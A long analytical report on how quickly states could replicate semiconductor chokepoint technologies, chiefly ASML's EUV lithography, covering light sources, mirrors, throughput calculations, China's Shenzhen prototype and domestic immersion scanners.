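# AI-accelerated replication of lithography and other chokepoint technologies

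## What a chokepoint technology is and what counts as reproducing it

A chokepoint technology is a product or process that others need and that only one or a few suppliers can provide. The best known of several in advanced chip-making is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds and sells these machines. A state without them or access to chips made with them will struggle to equip large AI data centres, however good its AI researchers are. In MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard*, Martin van den Brink, then ASML's outgoing technology chief, attributed a meeting between the Dutch prime minister and Xi Jinping to EUV machines rather than to the importance of the Netherlands.

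Such leverage lasts only until the customer, or a rival, can do without the supplier. Replication means gaining the ability to make a chokepoint product, or a working substitute, without its present supplier. The replication time runs from the decision to replicate until production is large and reliable enough to replace that supplier. States have long pursued indigenization, which means replacing foreign technology with domestic technology, and most of the evidence on its speed comes from China's effort in chips. A state ahead in AI could now use its AI systems to do the engineering and replicate a technology sooner. How much this matters depends on whether replication then takes two years or fifteen. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told MIT Technology Review that Chinese firms would eventually develop machines like ASML's, but added, "If it's in a decade, it will be too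 late."

### Making an advanced AI chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a bare disc of silicon, on which a factory (a "fab") builds circuits layer by layer. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 sets out the steps for a single layer:

1. The fab deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material.
2. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A scanner, the machine that projects a chip pattern onto a wafer, prints the pattern from a mask that holds the blueprint.
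4. The fab bakes and develops the wafer to fix the pattern in the resist.
5. Reactive gases etch away the excess material.
6. For some layers, the fab bombards the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties.
7. The fab strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer.

The whole journey takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

The scanner limits how small the features can be. The Rayleigh criterion gives this limit as CD = k₁ × λ / NA, where CD is the smallest printable feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (how wide a cone of light the optics gather and focus), and k₁ covers everything else engineers can tune in the process. Immersion DUV lithography, the older method, passes deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light with a wavelength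 fourteen times shorter but have an aperture of only 0.33, so at equal k₁ they print features about three and a half times smaller. ASML's newest EUV machines, called High NA, raise the aperture to 0.55 and shrink the features by another 40%.

A fab without EUV can use multipatterning, which prints one layer in several exposures to get finer features than one exposure allows. This takes more masks and more steps, and each extra step adds another chance of ruining the chip. Multipatterning is still a partial substitute for EUV, so the definition of replication has to include substitutes as well as copies.

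The processor then needs memory that can supply data fast enough. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked vertically and placed beside the processor. In the last stage, packaging, a manufacturer joins the memory and processor. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, an interposer, a specialised base layer, usually carries the signals between the side-by-side chips.

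### Who controls which steps

Estimates of market share differ in age and method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated shares of the tool market in 2024 from revenue that companies reported to a market research firm. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* covers more obscure tools but relies on data from about 2021. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives recent figures for memory, and Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* gives them for the resists that EUV machines require.

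| Step or input | Who holds it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | United States 96% (about 2021) | Lin |
| EUV scanners | Netherlands 100% | ASML |
| Lithography tools of all kinds | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | CSET |
| Deposition tools | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | CSET |
| Dry etching tools | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | CSET |
| Tools that coat wafers with resist | Japan 96% (about 2021) | Lin |
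| EUV photoresist | Japan about 90% | Digital Today |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea 83% (SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%), United States 18% (Micron) | Counterpoint Research |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan 90% (TSMC, in 2024) | Stanford Emerging Technology Review |

Germany may control the most important chokepoint of all, although it does not appear in the table. Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and ASML tells its investors that without Zeiss it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. Another German firm, Trumpf, makes the lasers for the EUV light source, and the device that drops molten tin into the laser's path comes from the United States. In a separate study of EUV's origins, CSET concludes that ASML has a monopoly on the tool but relies on a global supply chain. Anyone replicating an EUV scanner therefore has to replicate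 several other chokepoint products first, or find another way to do what they do.

A large market share does not by itself make a chokepoint. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers in Lin's data, but these are fairly simple machines, and five other countries also made them, including China. The American hold on design software has not stopped China and other countries from winning meaningful shares of the chip design market. Lin suggests that design may prove harder to control in the long run, since software and intellectual property are easier to transfer and use than equipment. CSET also warns that market share lags behind innovation and is a poor guide to what a given company can do. Nor does market share measure how long it would take a customer to manage without the seller, and nobody publishes figures for that.

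Factory capacity is also a poor guide. According to the OECD, China is one of five economies that together hold nearly 90% of the world's wafer fabrication capacity. But the OECD's *The chip landscape* stresses that one fab can seldom replace another, because fabs differ in the feature sizes they can produce and the processes they run. A country can therefore have many fabs and still be unable to make the chips it most wants.

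### Cut off, or dependent on friends

Discussions of chokepoints often run together the positions of China and the United States, which are quite different.

China's suppliers do not sell it their best products. The Dutch government began restricting exports of EUV machines to China in 2019, under American pressure, and later extended the limits to some immersion machines. American rules also limit what US citizens and residents may do to support equipment in China's advanced fabs. Customers in China still accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, down from 36.1% the year before. China buys the tools it is allowed to buy and tries to build the rest. The restrictions help Chinese toolmakers, because a Chinese fab that cannot get a foreign tool has a strong reason to buy a domestic one and help improve it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review predicts that the controls will hold China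 back in the short term but leave it less vulnerable to Western pressure later.

The United States can still buy everything it needs, but it is vulnerable because it has to buy so much from abroad. According to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025), it has 51% of the world's chip design and 47% of chip-making equipment, but 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging. Its suppliers are allies, and they depend on it in turn for parts, software and export licences. Replication would protect the United States if they refused to sell, which has not happened. A TSMC factory on American soil does not count as replication in the sense used here, because the United States would still depend on TSMC's knowledge to run it.

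The difference matters for anyone using China's record to judge what the United States could do. American engineers could start with the suppliers' machines running in domestic fabs, open access to parts, and colleagues who have worked for the suppliers, which should make them faster than Chinese engineers have been. But American chipmakers have little reason to use an inferior domestic scanner while ASML keeps delivering good ones, and a new tool improves mainly through use in a factory. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

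### Five stages of replication

"China has built an EUV machine" and "China can do without ASML" are claims about very different points on the same road. It helps to divide the road into five stages:

1. Component: a critical part, such as a light source or a mirror, works in the laboratory.
2. Complete machine: the whole machine or product works.
3. First output: it makes something usable, such as a test chip.
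4. Qualification: a factory puts the tool or material through the tests it must pass before production use, and accepts it.
5. Volume: it runs in quantity, with acceptable yield and cost.

Replication time runs until volume production. Most of the difficulty in the last two stages is raising yield, the share of chips, or of finished memory stacks, that work. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand, about 61% survive (0.999^500). If each step ruins one in a hundred, fewer than 1% survive. Factories raise yield through process research, which means finding the machine settings, materials and order of steps that produce working chips.

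Qualification can take years even when the maker has no rival and customers are keen. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML in March 2022, gave 2025 as the year High NA machines would enter high-volume manufacturing. By the end of 2025, customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on them, but qualification was still under way and ASML had moved the expected date to 2027.

A rival with a full set of drawings would still lack people with the necessary tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down and in some cases cannot write down. ASML reports that engineers with the expertise it needs are scarce, that it can seldom hire them from other industries, and that its machines take longer to learn as they grow more complex.

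EUV's history shows how many years can separate the stages. A Japanese researcher, Hiroo Kinoshita, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. In April 2001 a group of American national laboratories and chip companies presented the first full-scale prototype. The programme's manager said in Intel's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001), "We have proven that EUV lithography works," and the partners expected processors made with it in 2005 or 2006. The first commercial product with an EUV-made chip, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

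The prototype worked, as the manager said, but he explained in Laser Focus World's *Extreme ultraviolet lithography negotiates remaining obstacles* that its laser yielded only about a tenth of the power a production system would need. With a weak source, the machine prints too slowly to be worth the expense of running it. ASML shipped its own prototypes in 2006, and one of them made the first full-field test chips in 2008. A pre-production machine reached a Samsung research facility in 2010. In 2015, ASML was still warning investors that customers were holding back because the machines were too slow. The machines became economical only once the source reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. Even then, as Hofman recounts, chipmakers had to adapt their masks, resists and design software to the new light. By 2017, ASML had spent $6.5 billion and 17 years on the technology.

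These dates don't predict how long a latecomer would take, because someone replicating the machine today can skip the pioneers' exploratory work. The pioneers did not know whether EUV would work at all, had to weigh it against electron and ion beams, and tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nanometres before settling on 13.5. A latecomer can still learn from where the time went. Eighteen years passed between a complete machine that printed patterns and a product in the shops, and for most of that time the basic physics was not in doubt.

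Chinese announcements should be read the same way. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it says is 90% domestic. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, says it is three to five years from mass production. Its 15 watts are 6% of the power at which ASML's machines became commercially viable, and a light source is only one component of a lithography machine. China also has a complete EUV prototype, which according to TrendForce (2025) had generated light but not yet made a working chip. Even in the older deep ultraviolet technology, James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares five Chinese machines a year with ASML's 130.

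Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalls that a Chinese deep ultraviolet scanner caused a stir a few years ago, but has not heard of it being used in mass production. Ahn says South Korea could make a similar announcement tomorrow (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Esol, a Korean equipment maker, has developed an EUV source for inspection tools and printed a pattern with it, but Ahn thinks this matters little for commercial chip production.

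## Extreme ultraviolet lithography: China's prototype and the distance to production

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed in December that a team in a Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. As of October 2026, there is no public sign that the prototype has made a working chip. How far China still has to go depends on which parts of an EUV machine are hard to build, and why.

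### From tin droplet to wafer

An EUV scanner makes its light from molten tin. A generator shoots 50,000 droplets of it a second through a vacuum vessel. Each droplet is 30 micrometres wide, according to VerWey (2024) in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. One laser pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, and a second turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that each tin atom loses between seven and fourteen electrons. Tin in that state radiates strongly at 13.5 nanometres. The laser has to hit every droplet in the same way, because any variation changes the amount of light that reaches the chip.

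Cymer, an American company, builds the light source. ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer in 2012 and now owns it. Trumpf supplies the carbon dioxide laser, which it says took over 40 years of research, more than 20 of them with ASML (Kuo, 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*).

Very little of the electricity becomes useful light. Nagahama, Nishimiya and colleagues (2026), in *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency*, put the power consumption of these lasers at close to a megawatt and their efficiency at about 3%, which leaves some 30 kilowatts of laser light. In the best sources, the plasma turns 6% to 7% of that, a share called the conversion efficiency, into about 2 kilowatts of usable EUV light. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts to the scanner, so about two thirds of the EUV light is lost before it gets there.

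Much of the light is lost at the collector, a large curved mirror that gathers light from the plasma and focuses it at the scanner's entrance, a point called the intermediate focus. The collector catches only part of the light, and the tin exploding next to it can coat the mirror and make it less reflective.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the rest of the path runs through a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers whose weak reflections add up. At best, a mirror reflects about 70% of the light, according to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026).

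The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. A bump one nanometre high changes the light's path by two nanometres, or 15% of a wavelength, because the light travels there and back. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, uses a limit of 5% of a wavelength for the whole of a simpler two-mirror design. Finer roughness scatters light and reduces the image's contrast, which Shintake compares to the effect of fog. Zeiss makes these mirrors, and each one takes months.

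The mask is a mirror too, with the chip pattern laid over it in a material that absorbs the light. Two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, supply the blank masks, and Lasertec, also Japanese, makes machines that check them for defects. The light strikes the mask at an angle of 6 degrees, so the raised pattern casts small shadows that chip designers must correct for.

The scanner exposes the wafer one field at a time. It sweeps the mask and the wafer past a narrow strip of light in opposite directions. Because the optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, the mask moves four times as fast as the wafer. Each new layer must align with the layers beneath it. Intel reports an alignment error of 0.7 nanometres on its newest ASML machine, according to TrendForce. VDL of the Netherlands and Berliner Glas, a German firm that ASML owns, supply the wafer-handling systems.

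The last difficulty is that some spots on the resist get too few photons. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a deep ultraviolet one, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons, and the number reaching each spot varies proportionally more by chance. Shintake notes that large-scale production of logic chips needs a failure rate below 3 in 100 billion for the tiny contacts between layers. A higher dose reduces the variation but takes longer to deliver, so a weak light source means either slower production or more defects.

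ASML reportedly makes only 15% of the machine itself. The rest comes from about 5,000 suppliers.

### How much light a factory needs

The effect of a weak source on output takes only a short calculation:

exposure time per wafer = dose × exposed area ÷ power that reaches the wafer

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of 707 square centimetres. At a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, roughly what ASML assumed when it rated its early production machines, the wafer needs 14.1 joules of light, about the energy it takes to lift a litre of water a metre and a half.

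After the intermediate focus, four mirrors direct the light onto the mask, which reflects it to six more mirrors that project the image onto the wafer. If each of these eleven surfaces reflects 70%, about 2% of the light gets through (0.7¹¹ = 0.0198). A 250-watt source then puts 4.9 watts on the wafer, and the exposure takes 2.9 seconds. This would allow 1,260 wafers an hour.

ASML's machines managed 125 an hour with 250 watts in 2018, or one every 29 seconds. The idealised figure is ten times too high.

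The mirrors account for part of the error. Mirrors in a working machine reflect slightly less light than the best coatings, and the losses compound from one mirror to the next. If each mirror reflects 65% of the light, as Shintake assumes, only 0.9% gets through and the exposure takes 6.5 seconds.

That leaves about 22 seconds. Some of this time also makes up for lost light, because gas and protective films absorb a share, the mirrors don't all reflect best at the same wavelength, and some light misses the strip. For the rest, the machine isn't exposing anything, because it has to stop and reverse its stages after each of roughly a hundred fields, then swap the wafer and align the next one.

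With a weak source, output falls in proportion to power if the 22 seconds are all lost light, and by less if they are all handling time. The last column of the table gives both extremes.

| Source power | Power at the wafer, ideal | Exposure time, ideal | Wafers per hour, ideal | Wafers per hour, scaled from ASML's 2018 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 W | 0.3 W | 48 s | 76 | 7.5 to 28 |
| 100 W | 2.0 W | 7.2 s | 500 | 50 to 94 |
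| 250 W | 4.9 W | 2.9 s | 1,260 | 125 (actual) |
| 600 W | 11.9 W | 1.2 s | 3,020 | 144 to 300 |

The scaled column appears about right when checked against two other figures. TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026) gives ASML's forecast of around 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up to 50% more than now. That puts today's output near 220, in the middle of the range for 600 watts. Shintake estimates that a design that lets through 13 times as much light as a conventional machine would need 20 watts for 100 wafers an hour. A conventional machine would then need about 260 watts for the same output, close to what ASML found in practice.

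A 15-watt source could still be useful. A factory could match the output of one of ASML's 2018 machines with 5 to 17 machines that have 15-watt sources, or with two or three that have 100-watt sources. No commercial chipmaker would do this, since an ASML machine already costs more than $250 million and the slower machines would need a much larger building. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* argues that ASML chose the more complicated and powerful kind of source because it was so much more profitable for its customers. A government that wants chips at almost any price might choose differently.

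But extra machines can't make up for mirrors that blur the pattern, because every machine would produce the same faulty chips. Extra machines also don't help if the light source keeps breaking down. ASML estimates, in a figure VerWey cites, that a 7-nanometre-generation chip needs nine EUV exposures, so each wafer has to pass through a scanner nine times without a serious fault.

### The Shenzhen prototype

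Reuters based its account mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. A team of former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. They tried and failed to match the size of an ASML scanner, which is about as big as a school bus. They then made the prototype many times larger to get more power, and it fills almost an entire factory floor.

The project is part of a six-year government effort, and Huawei coordinates the companies, institutes and thousands of engineers involved. In 2019 China began aggressively recruiting chip specialists from abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. It especially sought recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff. One veteran received an identity card in a false name along with the bonus, and later recognised former colleagues in the laboratory who were also using false names. Reuters' sources said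 the work would have been nearly impossible without these recruits.

Many of the prototype's parts are foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the salvaged machines are presumably deep ultraviolet ones, which can provide mechanical parts and electronics but no EUV mirrors. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus.

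Using salvaged ASML parts is sensible for building one machine but would work poorly for building fifty, and a builder who depends on them can't yet make the machines without ASML.

The optics are the main weakness. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got EUV light into the machine's optical system, which allowed the prototype to start running in early 2025, but the mirrors still need a lot of refinement. Chinese toolmakers have similar trouble with the older technology. Their leading immersion scanner uses Zeiss lenses, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

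The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Working chips from a prototype are only the third of the five stages of replication, followed by qualification and volume production. Commentators often mistake these dates for the years when China will catch up with ASML.

Chinese announcements about lithography warrant distrust. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis the Washington think tank CSIS published before the Reuters report, explains that local governments, universities and firms compete for Beijing's attention and money, and reports of progress help them get both. The Shenzhen machine is a different case because the people running the project went to great lengths to hide it. The state-aligned Global Times attacked the Reuters story for relying on unnamed sources but, as Asia Times points out, didn't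 deny that the laboratory exists.

Later reports add little. In a survey from the summer of 2026, James writes that the prototype has not yet exposed a wafer and lists a first exposed wafer as one of three signs of progress to watch for. Reuters said only that the machine had produced no working chips, which is a weaker claim because a machine can print test patterns long before it makes a working chip. James cites no source for the stronger claim other than the Reuters investigation. James also notes that nobody confirmed claims in Chinese media that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography, but WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports no timetable.

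### China's light sources

Much more is public about the light sources, because several Chinese groups publish their results or show their devices at trade fairs. None has said its source is in the Shenzhen machine.

Lin Nan worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021 and once headed its light-source technology. In a March 2025 paper, Lin's team reported a conversion efficiency of 3.42% with a solid-state laser, which produces its beam in a crystal instead of a gas. That is a little above the 3.2% that ARCNL, a Dutch research centre, achieved in a comparable experiment in 2019, but well short of the roughly 5.5% needed for a commercial source. Nagahama and colleagues cite a higher figure, 4.7%, for lasers of about the same wavelength when several beams hit the target together.

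Solid-state lasers are a serious alternative to Trumpf's, though. They turn more of their electricity into light, and China already has a large industry that makes them. Nagahama and colleagues in Japan got 3.6% conversion from a slightly different kind of solid-state laser and put the share of electricity that such lasers turn into light at 10% to 15%. Multiplying the two implies that 0.36% to 0.54% of the electricity becomes EUV light, compared with about 0.2% for a carbon dioxide laser at 6% to 7% conversion. Solid-state lasers may also have room to improve, since *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) reports that they have so far achieved less than 30% of the conversion that theory predicts.

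The obstacle to production is total power. Lin's laser gave pulses of up to 600 millijoules. At 50,000 droplets a second, pulses of that size would add up to 30 kilowatts of laser light. A factory needs a laser of roughly that power to run a scanner, although a laboratory can measure conversion efficiency with a much weaker one. The best laser of the Japanese group's type has reached 270 watts.

At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng's team vaporises tin with a laser and then heats the vapour with an electric discharge. Chinese media put the source's output at around 100 watts. Asia Times cites analysts who think this method is hard to scale up, which is why it is usually used for inspecting masks and testing resists. TechInsights says the only EUV scanner with a discharge source went to imec, a Belgian research centre, in 2011, and describes the Chinese version as 15-year-old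 technology with a twentieth of the power. A twentieth of ASML's 600 watts would be 30 watts, not 100. The figures may differ because the power was measured at different points.

The same doubt applies to Langdao Silex's 15-watt source, because the company doesn't say where it measured the output. Researchers from Tsinghua University's gas discharge laboratory founded Langdao in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) takes its figures from the company's product page, which lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light, and over 100 hours of continuous running.

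HardverFokusz's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives the conversion efficiency as above 2%, so a 1,000-watt laser would produce about 20 watts at the plasma. If 15 watts reached the intermediate focus, Langdao would be losing only a quarter of its light, whereas ASML appears to lose about two thirds. Langdao seems more likely to have measured closer to the plasma, in which case a scanner might receive about 7 watts. All the published figures are minimums, so this is only a guess. The company lists the device as a low-power source and is developing a stronger one.

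A running time of 100 hours is also short by factory standards. At 7.5 wafers an hour, a run of that length would complete 750 wafer exposures, enough for about 83 finished wafers at nine exposures each. Li names long-term stability and power as the main engineering problems that remain.

*Hefei-based Lumiverse reveals current status of EUV technology in China* (Chen, 2025), a news story reposted on a chip-industry forum, claims that Hefei Lumiverse has a desktop-sized EUV source and that China is using it to make 14-nanometre chips. James's survey, written months later, doesn't mention it. A desktop device is very unlikely to approach the output of a source whose laser alone draws close to a megawatt.

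Jeff Koch, a chip analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China will have made "meaningful progress" once its light source has enough power, runs reliably and doesn't contaminate the machine too much. He has no doubt that this is technically possible and sees it as a matter of time. The publicly described light sources still fall short on power, and there is hardly any evidence about their reliability or contamination.

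### How ASML got there, and why Nikon and Canon did not

ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two decades to get from there to commercial chips in 2019. According to VerWey, however, ASML gave a small group modest resources to build a prototype in 2001, and the group took five more years. The full-scale prototype of 2001 was American and came from EUV LLC, an Intel-led consortium that ASML had joined in 1999.

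Any comparison with China depends on the starting point. Reaching production took 18 years from the American machine, but 13 years from 2006, when ASML shipped its own.

In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among candidates for next-generation lithography. Engineers then found ways to extend the use of deep ultraviolet light, which made EUV less urgent, and the 2001 crash cut research budgets across the industry. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV."

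ASML ran short of cash again after delivering its first pre-production machine in 2010, just as customers were starting to test its machines. In 2012 Intel invested $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, in return for shares and further EUV development. ASML offered to buy Cymer the same year to get the light source under control. It shipped its first production system in 2013, but the light source wasn't powerful enough for factory use until 2018.

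Nikon and Canon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, but both failed to bring EUV to market. Both had first backed other technologies, with Canon working on X-rays until 2001 and Nikon on electron beams until 2005. The American government also kept Japanese toolmakers out of EUV LLC because it feared Japanese competition. Japan set up its own programme, but by 2003 observers already described it as playing catch-up. Nikon reported in 2007 that its first two EUV machines were on their way to customers. Canon gave up in 2009, and Nikon followed in 2011 as costs kept rising.

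Nikon's case shows that a company can build complete EUV machines and still never reach production, even with decades of experience in precision optics, government support and access to foreign suppliers. But Nikon stopped because it couldn't expect to earn the money back against a rival that was ahead, and the Chinese government doesn't need its programme to make a profit. The Japanese failures are therefore better evidence of how expensive the last stages are than of whether a determined state could complete them.

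### The years a follower can skip

The pioneers had to search for the right technology, but China already knows that tin droplets work, that two laser pulses are better than one, which wavelength to use, and roughly how powerful the light source must be for factory use. It has also avoided most of the funding pauses they faced.

Most of these savings, however, apply to the stages ASML completed before 2006, and China has already used them. China's prototype puts it roughly where ASML was in 2006 or 2007, and arguably a little behind, since ASML's prototypes were already in outside research centres by then. One of them produced test chips in 2008. If China has working chips by 2028 or 2030, getting there from a prototype will have taken it three to five years, compared with about two for ASML.

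Eleven years then passed between ASML's test chips and the first commercial products. Here a follower can save some time but not all of it:

- **Light source.** ASML spent years finding out how to get from tens of watts to 250. Much of the physics is now in published papers, and former ASML staff know which approaches failed. But someone still has to build a laser of tens of kilowatts that runs for months.
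- **Mirrors.** ASML had Zeiss, which was already working on EUV optics in the 1990s. China has no such supplier and can't buy the mirrors, so it may take longer over this part than ASML did.
- **Masks and resists.** Both exist as commercial products, which ASML's first customers could not count on. They come largely from Japan, so China can benefit only for as long as Japan sells them or until it makes its own.
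- **Factory trials.** Three of the world's best chipmakers tested ASML's machines and told it what was wrong. Chinese fabs have less experience with the most advanced chips but a stronger motive to put up with a bad machine.

If all this halves the eleven years, and the first working chips come in 2030, volume production would begin around 2035 or 2036. If the mirrors prove as hard to make as they look and China saves no time, it would begin in 2041. A state willing to accept slow, expensive machines of about 100 watts could start a few years earlier than either date, provided the optics are good enough.

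Experts who spoke to Jo in October 2026 are more pessimistic, doubting that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that it would take "many, many years". Fouquet has an obvious interest in saying so, and the Shenzhen machine was already running by then, though this was not yet publicly known. If the Chinese programme continues at its present pace, the mid-2030s still seem the best guess, give or take several years.

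## Immersion scanners, etching and deposition: where Chinese toolmaking has and has not caught up

China is unlikely to have EUV machines in quantity before the mid-2030s. Until then it has to make its advanced chips with immersion DUV scanners, and nearly all of those in its fabs come from ASML. China is closer to building its own immersion scanner, and its fabs are now testing one. In etching and deposition, Chinese firms are much further along and have begun to displace American and Japanese suppliers.

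### The Chinese immersion scanner

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-backed company, has been trying to build DUV scanners since 2002. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, describes a poor record. In 2011 SMEE had a prototype that used 193-nanometre light without the water used in immersion scanners, but it never sold steadily. A simpler machine brought in about $50 million before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics rather than industrial engineers had checked the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine".

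SMEE designed its immersion scanner, the SSA800, for 28-nanometre chips. ("28-nanometre" is the name of a chip generation from around 2011, not the size of any particular feature.) In December 2023 a shareholder wrote online that SMEE had succeeded in developing the scanner, then deleted the post. Two years later the science ministry ordered an older type of SMEE machine, which prints 110-nanometre features. Its model number included "800", which led to rumours that it was the SSA800. According to James, no fab had deployed the SSA800 as of summer 2026.

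Yuliangsheng, a start-up founded in 2022, got further. It is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in 2025. The Financial Times likened the scanner to an ASML model from 2008.

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company had started making immersion scanners. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which has about $1 billion in capital and has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, so "mass production" overstates the scale.

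Accounts since July conflict. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, while the Reuters report a day earlier said deliveries were still to come. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026, but named Yuliangsheng as the maker. The two companies share an address in Shanghai, so the two counts may include some of the same machines. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), SMIC and Huawei are trying the scanner on simpler chips first, and SMIC still relies on ASML's machines.

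SMEE also announced at a 2026 trade fair that a 28-nanometre immersion scanner was in the final stage of customer validation. In November it showed a new range of lithography machines and said they were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). As of early December, there are no public test results for any Chinese immersion scanner.

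### Two undisclosed numbers

ASML's best immersion scanners place one pattern on top of another with an error (overlay) of 2.5 nanometres and expose 330 wafers an hour (throughput). Aishengna has disclosed neither figure.

Overlay determines whether a scanner is useful for multipatterning. Suppose a fab wants lines with gaps of 20 nanometres, which is too fine for one immersion exposure. It can print every second line, then print the lines in between in a second pass through the scanner. If the second set lands 2.5 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 22.5 and 17.5 nanometres, which a chip designer can probably tolerate. The machine the science ministry ordered from SMEE has a specified overlay of 15 nanometres. An error that large would leave gaps of 35 and 5 nanometres, and many of the lines would short-circuit.

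Most layers of a 28-nanometre chip need only one exposure, so a scanner that can make those chips may still not align repeated exposures precisely enough to make 7-nanometre ones. Press reports say the Chinese scanner could reach 7 nanometres, or even 5, but this assumes an alignment accuracy, or overlay, that nobody outside the project has seen.

Fabs can get around part of the problem by printing widely spaced lines, depositing a thin film on the sides of each one, and etching away the original line, which leaves two thin lines in its place. The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so overlay matters less, although later exposures that cut the lines to length still have to land accurately. This method relies less on the scanner and more on deposition and etching tools, where China is stronger.

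Throughput decides how many chips a small number of scanners can support. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7-nanometre process needs about 19 multipatterning masks up to the second layer of wiring without EUV, and about 10 with it. Each mask requires a pass through a scanner. A machine that exposes 330 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time could handle those 19 passes for about 8,800 wafers a month. One that exposes 100 an hour and runs half the time could handle 1,900. Five Chinese scanners might support anywhere from fewer than 10,000 to 44,000 wafers a month, and fewer if other layers also need them.

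### Lenses, lasers and Japanese parts

A DUV scanner has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen main groups. China lags in two of these groups, projection lenses and light sources, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the Zeiss lenses in Yuliangsheng's scanner probably came from the second-hand market. That market may be able to supply enough lenses for a dozen test machines, but not for an industry.

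Huawei is trying to create a domestic supplier. In 2023 a fund it backs paid about $15 million for 37% of Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a maker of precision optics, which valued the whole company at about $40 million. The Zeiss division that makes ASML's lenses had revenue of €4.1 billion in 2024.

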